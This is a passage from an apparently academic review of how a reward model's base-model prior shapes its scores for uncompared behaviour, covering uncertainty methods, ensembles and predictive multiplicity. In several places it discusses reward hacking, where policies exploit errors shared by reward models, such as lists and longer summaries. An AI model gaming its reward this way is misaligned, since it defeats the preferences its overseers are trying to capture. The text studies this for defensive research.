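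Murthy and colleagues studied policies, not reward models, and trained them on preferences for only one pass. They first fine-tuned all the models on the preferred answers, which may have made the base models look more alike. Their results support the finding that a base model's influence can outlast preference training, but the study did not test whether this influence comes from the scores of answers that people never compared.

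### Limits of the evidence

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct replication of the controlled training runs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest independent evidence. It had reward models with different base models rank full-length answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank the answers of their own base model, or of close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The tendency was slight, but it held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. It may reflect a familiar style more than a difference in values.

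Almost all the evidence about agency and communion comes from one-word answers, which language models rarely give. Christian and colleagues (2025) searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but the search was not exhaustive. The training runs cover three families of base models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers also did not train any policies on their reward models, so the effect on what users see can only be inferred from the top-scoring words.

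Nobody measured whether the test prompts lay outside the queried region, which is the most important omission for the question of prior dependence. They probably did, because preference data sets contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. But the data may have included longer answers about love, freedom or careers that affected the scores. One could check by calculating how much of the difference between the representations of "love" and "freedom" lies outside the span of the differences between compared responses. If the gap between reward models were larger for pairs with more of their difference outside that span, that would directly support the explanation.

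The word "pretraining" in the paper's title also needs qualification, because the controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models and so show the combined effect of pretraining and instruction tuning. Only the probabilities of the purely pretrained models link the difference to pretraining alone. Even pretraining may include the results of earlier alignment work. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

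Different biases seem to come from different stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) concludes that the cognitive biases it studied come mainly from pretraining, with a small contribution from random variation in training. Sycophancy seems to come mostly from fine-tuning. In one comparison of training stages, cues in the prompt led models away from answers they knew in 5.3% of cases after pretraining and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Some reward models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even as answers to a positive question. Christian and colleagues (2025) suspect that the preference comparisons caused this, because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers.

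### Whether a pretrained prior is welcome

Many developers would say that the influence of pretraining, which has so far looked like a source of error, is the reason to use a language model at all. A reward model that started from random weights would have to learn the meaning of every word from the comparisons. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason developers usually fine-tune language models instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that pretrained models already have much of the competence that later training brings out. Human writing is full of moral judgements, so pretraining on so much of it may well teach a model more about what people value than 100,000 comparisons could.

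The first part of this objection is clearly right. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing a better base model improved reward models by up to 14% over the most common choice. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same two data sets, which contain about 350,000 comparisons in total. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of their best reward model for each base.

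| Base model | Average | Factual accuracy | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Qwen-based reward models score 7 to 10 points higher on maths than Llama-based ones, although all learned from the same comparisons. Instruction tuning raises the average score for both families, but it raises the safety score for Llama and lowers it for Qwen. Large differences between base models therefore remain even with 350,000 comparisons, and some of these differences reflect real knowledge.

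Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy did not always produce better policies. Malik and colleagues' reward models based on Llama 8B Instruct had some of the highest benchmark scores, but reinforcement learning with them produced policies that averaged 54.5 to 56.4 on later tests. Reward models from the Tulu family, which matched the policy in training, mostly scored lower on the benchmark but produced policies that averaged 59.5 to 60.7. Tulu and Llama 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so this difference must come from later training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that a matching reward model's advantage may come partly from its sensitivity to the style of particular models.

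The second part of the objection, that models learn human values in pretraining, confuses having an informative prior with having one that is right about values. A prior is informative if it gives definite predictions before the reward model is trained on any comparisons. It is right about values if those predictions match what people would choose. The two are easy to connect for a maths problem, because the correct answer doesn't depend on whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent. The correct ranking of "love" and "freedom" does depend on that. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models both make informative predictions, but where they rank two words in opposite orders, at most one of them can be right about a given group of people.

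A language model may be able to describe the values of Buddhists, libertarians and trade unionists equally well. But a reward model has to give each answer a single score, and the pretraining text does not determine whose values that score should reflect.

Some of what pretraining contributes is unrelated to values. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to more common words. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, eight of the ten models still did this when asked for the worst thing ever, five when asked for the greatest, and two when asked for the best. A word is not a better answer just because people use it more often, even if the base model's information about word frequency is accurate.

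The most direct way to tell whether a prior is right about values, and not just informative, is to find pairs on which reward models with different base models disagree and ask people about them. If one model predicts that 60% of people will choose "love" over "freedom", the other predicts 40%, and one of them is right, about 57 answers are enough on average to give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct model. The researchers would need to keep these answers out of training and repeat the test over many pairs, since a base model could be right about some values and wrong about others.

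They would also have to decide whom to ask. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compared reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics and found the models poorly aligned with several of the groups. The website EloEverything already has 1.8 million comparisons of people, things and ideas from more than 12,000 users, and Christian and colleagues (2025) used it as an outside check on reward models. But its users are volunteers, and a base model that predicts their choices well could still predict other people's choices badly.

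Agreement between base models would be much weaker evidence. Llama, Gemma and Qwen presumably learned from many of the same web pages, so they could share a mistake about what people value. If they did, changing the base model would leave the scores the same, and the prior would look harmless.

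## Stated uncertainty and what it leaves out

Some reward models give a margin of error with each score. Developers use these margins to choose which pairs annotators compare next and, increasingly, to steer a policy away from answers with uncertain scores. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys this shift from measuring uncertainty to acting on it. Most methods compute the margin from a single prior, so it measures how uncertain the score is if that prior is right. This limits its use as a warning about answers that annotators haven't compared.

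### Uncertainty within one prior and disagreement between priors

Suppose several priors are reasonable, and prior k has weight wₖ after the comparisons. For any quantity h, such as a difference between two scores, prior k gives a mean mₖ and a variance vₖ. If m is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σ wₖ vₖ + Σ wₖ (mₖ − m)²

The first sum is the average variance within priors, and the second is the variance of the means across priors. A model with one prior can give only its own vₖ.

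In the three-kernel example, the squared-exponential kernels with length scales 1 and 3 predicted −0.34 and +1.30 for r(3) − r(1), with variances of 1.64 and 1.58. With equal weights, the variance within priors is 1.61 and the variance between them is 0.67, so the choice of prior accounts for about 29% of the total of 2.28. Two developers who each used one of these kernels would recommend opposite behaviours but report nearly the same standard deviation, and neither standard deviation would include the variance between priors.

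Adding the linear kernel, with equal weights on all three kernels, raises the share of variance between priors to 47%. But it lowers the total variance to 2.03, because the linear kernel's variance is zero, which pulls down the average variance within priors. A smaller total variance therefore doesn't always mean better knowledge.

The variance between priors also leaves out some of their differences. For r(10) − r(1), the two squared-exponential kernels predict −0.50 and −0.43, so the variance between them is only about 0.001. However, their own predictive variances are 1.8 and 14.3. Both return to the prior mean far from the data, but they differ widely in how far a distant score could be from that mean.

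### What each method varies

The usual methods for estimating uncertainty in language-model rewards all change some part of the model to produce a spread of scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them in a common framework.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | The starting weights of several small networks that turn a representation into a score | The base model and its representation |
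| Ensemble of adapters | The starting weights of small matrices added throughout the network, and of the final layers | The pretrained weights underneath |
| Dropout | Which parts of the final representation the model ignores on each pass | The base model and one trained set of weights |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of the last layer, under a normal prior | The representation and the form of the prior |

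All four also keep the Bradley–Terry formula and the base model fixed. The first three measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the resulting scores.

That standard deviation means little if the members place their scores at different levels. Comparisons only constrain the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two members could agree on every preference and still give scores ten points apart. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

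For answers outside the queried region, the spread across an ensemble of heads depends on how the developer set the starting weights. With linear heads and plain gradient descent, training leaves the heads' initial disagreement exactly unchanged in directions orthogonal to the differences between compared answers. Developers usually choose the scale of the random starting weights to make training work well, without considering human preferences.

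Dropout can give a higher uncertainty estimate for a feature that people compared than for one they didn't. For example, a linear head might have a weight of 2 on thoroughness and 0 on politeness, after training on answers that differed only in thoroughness. Dropping each feature 10% of the time, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives the reward for a unit of thoroughness a standard deviation of 0.67. The standard deviation for a unit of politeness is 0, because dropping a feature with no weight changes nothing, so the estimate implies complete certainty about politeness even though people never compared it.

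### The linear head and its regulariser

The Bayesian linear head makes its assumptions easiest to see. Its reward is r = θ · z, where z is the base model's representation of the prompt and answer. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/λ in every direction. The Laplace approximation then gives a posterior with covariance H⁻¹, where

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, and w is larger when the model finds the choice hard to predict. The stated uncertainty of a score is

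u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

For a difference between two scores, z becomes the difference t between the two representations. If t is at right angles to every compared difference, the sum contributes nothing, so Ht = λt and

u = |t| / √λ

For a given t, the margin of error then depends only on the regulariser λ. If a developer makes λ four times larger, the margin falls by half, even though the developer has learned nothing new about what people want.

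In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, the preferred answer is one unit more thorough and one unit more polite. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the weights w to save computation, and the table also leaves them out.

| λ | Uncertainty for a difference of (1, 1) | Uncertainty for a difference of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

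A million comparisons of the same kind would shrink the values in the middle column and leave those in the last column unchanged. Held-out comparisons of the same kind don't help in choosing λ either, because the margins they test hardly depend on it. *RewardUQ* tunes settings such as regularisation strength on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback. This is a sensible way to get good margins for similar answers, but the same λ also sets the margins in directions that UltraFeedback hardly covers.

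More exact Bayesian computation would not remove the dependence on the prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove that if a weight never affects predictions on the training data, and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits, trained on images whose corner pixels are always black. The weights on those pixels keep their prior distribution, so they add noise to the predictions when a new image has a corner pixel that isn't black.

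The practical effect can be large. A carefully computed Bayesian average of networks classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way, although the Bayesian average had been over five percentage points more accurate on normal photographs. Izmailov and colleagues improved the result by giving the prior less variance in directions where the training data do not vary.

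Stated uncertainty also depends on architecture. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and found that common architectures produced uncertainties that did not reflect where the training data lay. They explain this with a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region can show which function is right, and the model is then certain everywhere, even far from any data. The linear kernel became certain about behaviour 3 in the same way. D'Angelo and Henning also argue that assumptions that help a model generalise may reduce its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want a warning.

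### Models that differ only in their random seeds

Running a training procedure several times can reveal what it leaves undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that such models can behave very differently on other data in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, sometimes when the models differed only in their random seed.

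Underspecification differs from a flaw in the training data that misleads every model. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, the model that is most accurate on those photographs will rely on the ink, and retraining with another seed should produce the same mistake. When the problem is underspecification, retraining changes the mistakes. Comparing models trained with different seeds can therefore reveal errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that all runs share.

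Early work on reward models found this limit. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from one pretrained language model. They gave each member a new random final layer, then trained its whole network on a different random half of the comparisons. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but using disagreement between members to choose training comparisons gave no better results than choosing them at random.

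To find out why, they trained a model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error against those predictions was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them measure how much reward models vary when they share a pretrained model, separately from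 how much they vary across pretrained models.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6). They differed much more in which answers they selected. Given 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Some of those disagreements may have been between nearly equal answers, but the choice of seed affected more than close calls, because models with other pretraining seeds gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than models that shared a pretraining seed with the model that chose them.

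A new seed is a small change to a prior, since the architecture, text collection and training recipe stay the same. The Llama and Gemma models in the previous section differed in all three. If a new seed alone can change most of the winners, the spread across fine-tuning runs probably understates the effect of the base model by a wide margin.

Averaging reward models over pretraining seeds improved results. In best-of-n selection of summaries with the largest models, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model that might share the ensembles' errors, because it was trained on the same data. A separate language model, prompted to compare summaries, also favoured the ensemble of pretraining seeds. For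 dialogue, its judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single models.

All five reward models in the ensemble still shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that a policy can move far from the training data to regions where every member makes the same extrapolation error.

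### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison so far of ways to compute the margin. It trains reward models on three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests them on RewardBench. The starting models are either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions of Qwen3 already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

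The main metric rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident when the intervals around the two answers' scores do not overlap. The Bayesian linear head did best on this metric in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods rely on a frozen representation, and both did much better when they started from an existing reward model. Adapters and dropout did better than these two when the starting point was a general language model.

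Model size and initialisation affected the results more than anything else. Every method in the comparison holds these choices, among others, fixed when it computes a margin. A developer choosing between dropout and an ensemble may therefore be working on the smaller problem. The finding is only indirect evidence about priors, because the score partly rewards accuracy, and a better starting model could raise it without making the margins better calibrated. *RewardUQ* also did not train policies with these reward models, so it does not show which margins would help most during reinforcement learning.

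### Calibration on a benchmark

A developer might answer that the margins can be checked. A reward model is calibrated if people choose the first answer in about 70% of the pairs where it gives that answer a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. *RewardUQ* reports average calibration errors below 0.1 for two representative model sizes, on a benchmark that differs from the training data. This is evidence that the probabilities remain roughly calibrated when the kind of answer changes somewhat.

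Good calibration on a benchmark is weak evidence about anything the benchmark does not contain. The usual measure groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, weighting each group by its size. If a model is badly wrong about 1% of the pairs, those pairs can add at most 0.01 to the average, well below the limit of 0.05 that *RewardUQ* uses to select models. Reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection may then favor the kind of answer the model misjudges, until such answers make up most of what users see.

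The check on the intervals is even more lenient. It counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the average bounds for a group, so a model that always gave an interval of 0% to 100% would pass. *RewardUQ* avoids rewarding this by also counting how often the model is confident. But neither measure would detect a model whose intervals were sensible on the benchmark and far too narrow elsewhere.

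Better calibration on the same benchmark cannot show which prior is right outside the benchmark's range. For example, the linear kernel and its folded version would have identical calibration on any benchmark made of behaviours up to 1, but they make opposite predictions about behaviour 3.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, show that such alternatives are easy to find, at least for images. They trained several models on the same data with a penalty that forced them to rely on different features. In one case, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, performance on data like the training data cannot identify which model will do best on other data. The same reasoning applies to calibration, since it is also an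 average over the test data.

### Acting cautiously

Perhaps a developer need not know the right score for an unfamiliar answer. The policy could simply avoid answers whose scores are uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out what this means when training has the usual KL penalty with price β. They replace the single score with a distribution and derive two effective rewards:

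optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The optimistic version comes from treating good answers as something to infer, and averaging exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. The pessimistic version comes from imagining an adversary who may shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays a price for moving it. If a score is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and β = 1, the optimistic reward is 1.43 and the pessimistic one is 0.57. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two become

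μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β

Several common rules for ensembles are special cases of the pessimistic formula. As β grows, the formula approaches the members' average score, and as β approaches 0, it approaches the lowest score any member gives. For normal distributions, it exactly equals the mean minus the variance times 1/(2β). Bayes' rule does not determine which attitude a developer should take toward uncertainty. Averaging the ordinary training objective over the posterior adds neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty, because the result depends on each reward only through its mean.

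The table applies the formulas to r(3) − r(1), treating behaviour 1 as a safe reference whose reward is known.

| Kernel | Optimistic, β = 1 | Mean | Pessimistic, β = 1 | Pessimistic, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | +0.48 | −0.34 | −1.16 | −1.98 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 3 | +2.09 | +1.30 | +0.51 | −0.28 |
| Linear | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

There is a good case for caution here because it makes the choice robust to the length scale. The two squared-exponential kernels disagree about which behaviour is better if the system uses the mean, but both favour behaviour 1 under pessimism with β = 0.5. Optimism with β = 1 also makes the two kernels agree, but on the behaviour that nobody compared.

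Pessimism does not help with the linear kernel, because its stated uncertainty is zero and a penalty of any size leaves its recommendation unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which proposes a related penalty, explicitly states the necessary assumption that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. This is an assumption about the prior, and comparisons inside the queried region cannot confirm that it holds for behaviour outside that region.

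Including several priors in the distribution extends the protection. With length scale 3 alone and β = 1, the pessimistic reward for behaviour 3 is +0.51. With equal weights on length scales 1 and 3, it is −0.64, because the distribution now includes the disagreement between them. Hahami and colleagues note that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable, and they put the relative error at about 71% for five members.

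The table penalises uncertainty about a difference from a reference. If a developer instead penalises uncertainty about each behaviour's own score, the penalised score can favour an uncompared behaviour more strongly than the mean does. Under length scale 3, the variance of r(1) is 7.1 and that of r(3) is 4.7, because the datum about behaviours 0 and 1 constrains their difference but not much their common level. With β = 1, the penalty therefore increases the lead of behaviour 3, which was not compared, from 1.30 to 2.47.

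Another cautious option is to keep the policy near its starting point, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. The KL penalty limits the damage, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it works well alongside better reward models. But the amount of protection depends on how the policy distributes its changes across answers. A total divergence of 1 is enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a thousand to about 22% if the policy concentrates on that answer. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that annotators often compare answers from some other model, so even answers near the starting policy may be unlike the training data. And because the penalty applies to all movement, it also discourages improvements on which the developer trusts the reward model.

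### When the priors share an error

Penalizing disagreement between reward models has almost no effect when they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose a starting policy writes 8% of its answers as lists, and people don't care about the format. Five reward models score lists 3 points higher than other answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models. With β = 0.5, the pessimistic formula reduces that lead to 2.96, and the optimal policy writes lists 97% of the time, almost exactly as often as it would with no penalty.

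Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores can separate an answer's true quality from error that all the models share. They write each model's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged, and so would the disagreement between models.

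If each model's error is a shared part with variance C plus an independent part with variance I, then for J models

variance of the average error = C + I/J

expected disagreement = I (J − 1)/J

With a shared error variance of C = 1, an independent error variance of I = 0.25 and five models, the average has an error variance of 1.05, while the expected variance between models is only 0.20. Using fifty models would reduce the average's error variance to 1.005. Changing the independent error variance affects both figures, but a larger shared error variance raises only the average's error variance, which nobody can observe from the scores.

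In one of their tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. If the average correlation between errors stayed the same, averaging any number of models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about 1.8 independent ones. Both figures may be somewhat too low, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and that model's mistakes look like an error that all the others share.

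They also compared ways of combining five models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and a rule that penalised disagreement between the models for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The single model they had selected as best chose correctly for 7.5%. The language model that wrote the attempts solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the penalty. On average, ensembles of five models overrated the selected answers clearly less than single models did.

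Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements or a program that checks the answer. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the error using two outside measures of quality whose mistakes are unrelated. They tried it on the maths problems, with an exact check of the answer as one of the measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs.

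## How to report dependence on the prior

Developers usually report only a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. That accuracy shows little about how the scores for behaviour outside the comparisons would change under another prior. To find out, someone has to build several models that fit the comparisons about equally well and see where their scores differ. Others can check the result only if the developer also publishes the method.

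### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Accuracy does limit how much two models can disagree, but only on pairs that people have judged. If two models pick different winners for such a pair, one of them must be wrong, so there cannot be more disagreements than errors. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turn this into a bound. If the best model has an error rate of R and a competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, then

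share of cases on which they disagree ≤ 2R + ε

If one reward model is right on 75% of a benchmark's pairs and a competitor is right on 74%, the two could pick different winners for up to 51% of the pairs. Their accuracy scores put no limit on how often they disagree on pairs without a human judgement.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared language classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Pairs of models agreed on over 90% of ordinary test examples in all but one task. On a challenge set with a different kind of example, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

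Benchmark scores are still useful for what they measure. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model's score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected by best-of-16, averaged over tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. Those tasks mostly have correct answers, and several resemble parts of the benchmark, so the result is no reason to expect two models with the same score to agree about "love" and "freedom".

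### A checklist

For a claim about prior dependence to be checkable, a developer needs to publish:

1. the rule for deciding which behaviours belong to the queried region, and the features it uses
2. the priors in the test, the reason for counting each as reasonable, and any priors the developer tried and dropped
3. everything that stayed the same across the models, including the comparisons and the response formula
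4. the source of the test pairs and the way the developer sampled them
5. the change that counts as a different decision, chosen before anyone sees the results
6. every model's prediction for every test pair.

With a linear readout, the developer can use the span condition to define the queried region, but has to say how much variation in a direction counts as enough. The region can also differ between models, as it did between the explicit and implicit readouts. A cautious rule would treat a pair as outside the region unless the comparisons settle it under every model in the test.

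*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) classifies design choices in a way that helps with the second item. It calls a choice intentional if the developer understands its effect and wants it, conventional if it follows habit or convenience, and arbitrary if nobody can predict its effect, as with a random seed. Picking a pretrained model because it is the only one available doesn't count as intentional. Conventional and arbitrary choices are the obvious ones to vary, since the developer has no good reason to prefer them to the alternatives. An intentional choice, such as making the score ignore flattery, could stay fixed if the developer defends it openly.

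Test pairs should include answers from the policy after training, because reward models tend to disagree more about those answers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, sampled its answers every 2,000 steps, and ranked them with each of their reward models. The rankings agreed less after reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Testing only pairs from the starting policy would have understated this disagreement.

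Sampling pairs at random from a stated source stops a developer from choosing easy ones. But even if none of 100 random pairs flips, the true flip rate could still be about 3%. Rare, high-stakes pairs therefore need a separate test, with its own reported results.

### Three measures

Suppose five reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well, with held-out accuracies between 74% and 75%. The developer plans to use model A. Model B has a different random seed, C has an implicit readout, and D and E start from other base models. The table gives each model's probability that people would prefer the first behaviour in six pairs that people did not compare. In each pair, the behaviour that A favours is listed first.

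| Pair | A | B | C | D | E | Range | Smallest weight that flips A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80–0.92 | none |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.40–0.70 | 0.67 (D) |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.50 (E) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.30–0.80 | 0.60 (C) |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25–0.65 | 0.38 (E) |
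| 6 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.90 | none |

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which at least one other model reverses A's preference. Here it is four out of six, or 67%. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability any model gives.

The last column measures how much the prior must change to reverse A's preference. It mixes A's prior with the prior behind one other model, k, giving weight ε to the latter. If both priors make the comparisons equally probable, the mixture predicts (1 − ε)p_A + εp_k, which reaches 0.5 when

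ε = (p_A − 0.5) / (p_A − p_k)

For pair 5 and model E this is 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38, so anyone who gives E's prior more than 38% of the weight should expect people to prefer the second behaviour. With a Gaussian process, the developer could instead publish the smallest change in a kernel parameter that reverses the choice. In the three-kernel example, that change was an increase in length scale from 1 to about 1.33.

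No single measure of dependence on the prior is enough. The preference in pair 3 flips under two of the four alternatives, but all five models score the two behaviours almost equally, so a wrong choice would probably do little harm. The preference in pair 6 never flips, which is all that matters if the system only has to pick one of the two behaviours. For reinforcement learning, the strength of the preference matters as well. If the starting policy produces both behaviours equally often and β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the first 2.25 times as often as the second under model A and 81 times as often under model D.

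### Predictive multiplicity

Researchers have developed similar measures for models that predict loan defaults, disease or crime. They call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform about equally well make conflicting predictions about individual cases.

Marx and colleagues define two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline model, so the flip rate is ambiguity applied to uncompared pairs. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the table, switching to D or E changes two of the six preferences and switching to B or C changes one, so discrepancy is 33%.

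Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ a lot in practice. For a well-known data set on whether criminal defendants reoffend, Marx and colleagues considered linear models up to one percentage point less accurate than the best. Switching to one of these could change the prediction for over 17% of people (discrepancy), while 44% of people had a prediction that depended on the choice of model (ambiguity). Ambiguity is more useful to someone worried about one particular behaviour, and discrepancy to a developer who wants to know how differently a system might behave after one change of reward model.

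Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extend both measures to probabilities and introduce the range, which they call the viable prediction range. They count a conflict when a competing model moves the baseline's probability by at least δ, and leave δ to the user because a difference that is harmless in one application may be serious in another. With δ = 0.25, ambiguity in the table is still 67%, but pair 6 now counts and pair 3 does not. Discrepancy rises to 50% because model D moves three probabilities by 0.30. If a system declined to act whenever models conflicted on a case, ambiguity would be the share of cases it declined.

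Ambiguity can look alarming when many cases are close calls. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) found high ambiguity among 100 models on three data sets, and attributed it to classifiers that gave the possible answers similar scores in most cases. This is a good reason to publish the range next to the flip rate.

### How many models a test needs

Nobody can list every neural network that fits a set of comparisons, so any test relies on a sample. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found that a fairly small sample can be enough if it is varied. On the reoffending data, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the more than two million equally acceptable trees that an exhaustive search found.

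Varying the training data mattered more than adding models. In a test on artificial data where the researchers knew which cases were undecidable, 10,000 trees trained on the same data missed much of the conflict, while 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample, came close to the right answer. For each case, Frohnapfel and colleagues compute a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. In the invented table, it is 0.4 for pairs 3 and 5, and 0.2 for pairs 2 and 4.

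The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't show that five reward models are enough. "Small" here means hundreds of decision trees, which take far less compute to train than language models. The test cases also came from the same population as the training data, whereas a test of prior dependence concerns behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the sample lacked variety.

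A developer should also train one set of reward models on identical comparisons and another on resampled ones, and publish the two results separately. The disagreement caused by resampling should shrink with more comparisons, unlike disagreement between priors outside the queried region.

A developer can search for the extreme models directly instead of relying on random variation to find them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues take one case at a time and retrain the model under the constraint that its prediction for that case reaches a chosen value. If overall performance stays within the tolerance, the new model counts as a competitor. For a reward model, the constraint would be that it scores the second behaviour above the first in a pair that humans did not compare. If the model can meet this constraint without fitting the human comparisons any worse, those comparisons did not determine which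 behaviour in the pair ranks higher. The method is for convex problems such as logistic regression, so it covers training a linear readout on a frozen representation but not training a whole network.

### What papers disclose now

Recent papers on reward models differ in how much they report about variation, and most of what they report concerns accuracy. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which turns human comparisons into written grading rules, repeated its whole procedure five times with different seeds and different samples of the comparisons. Accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points (one standard deviation), while the method's gain on one benchmark was 6.5 points. This is good evidence that the gain was not luck, but the five sets of rules may still have picked different winners.

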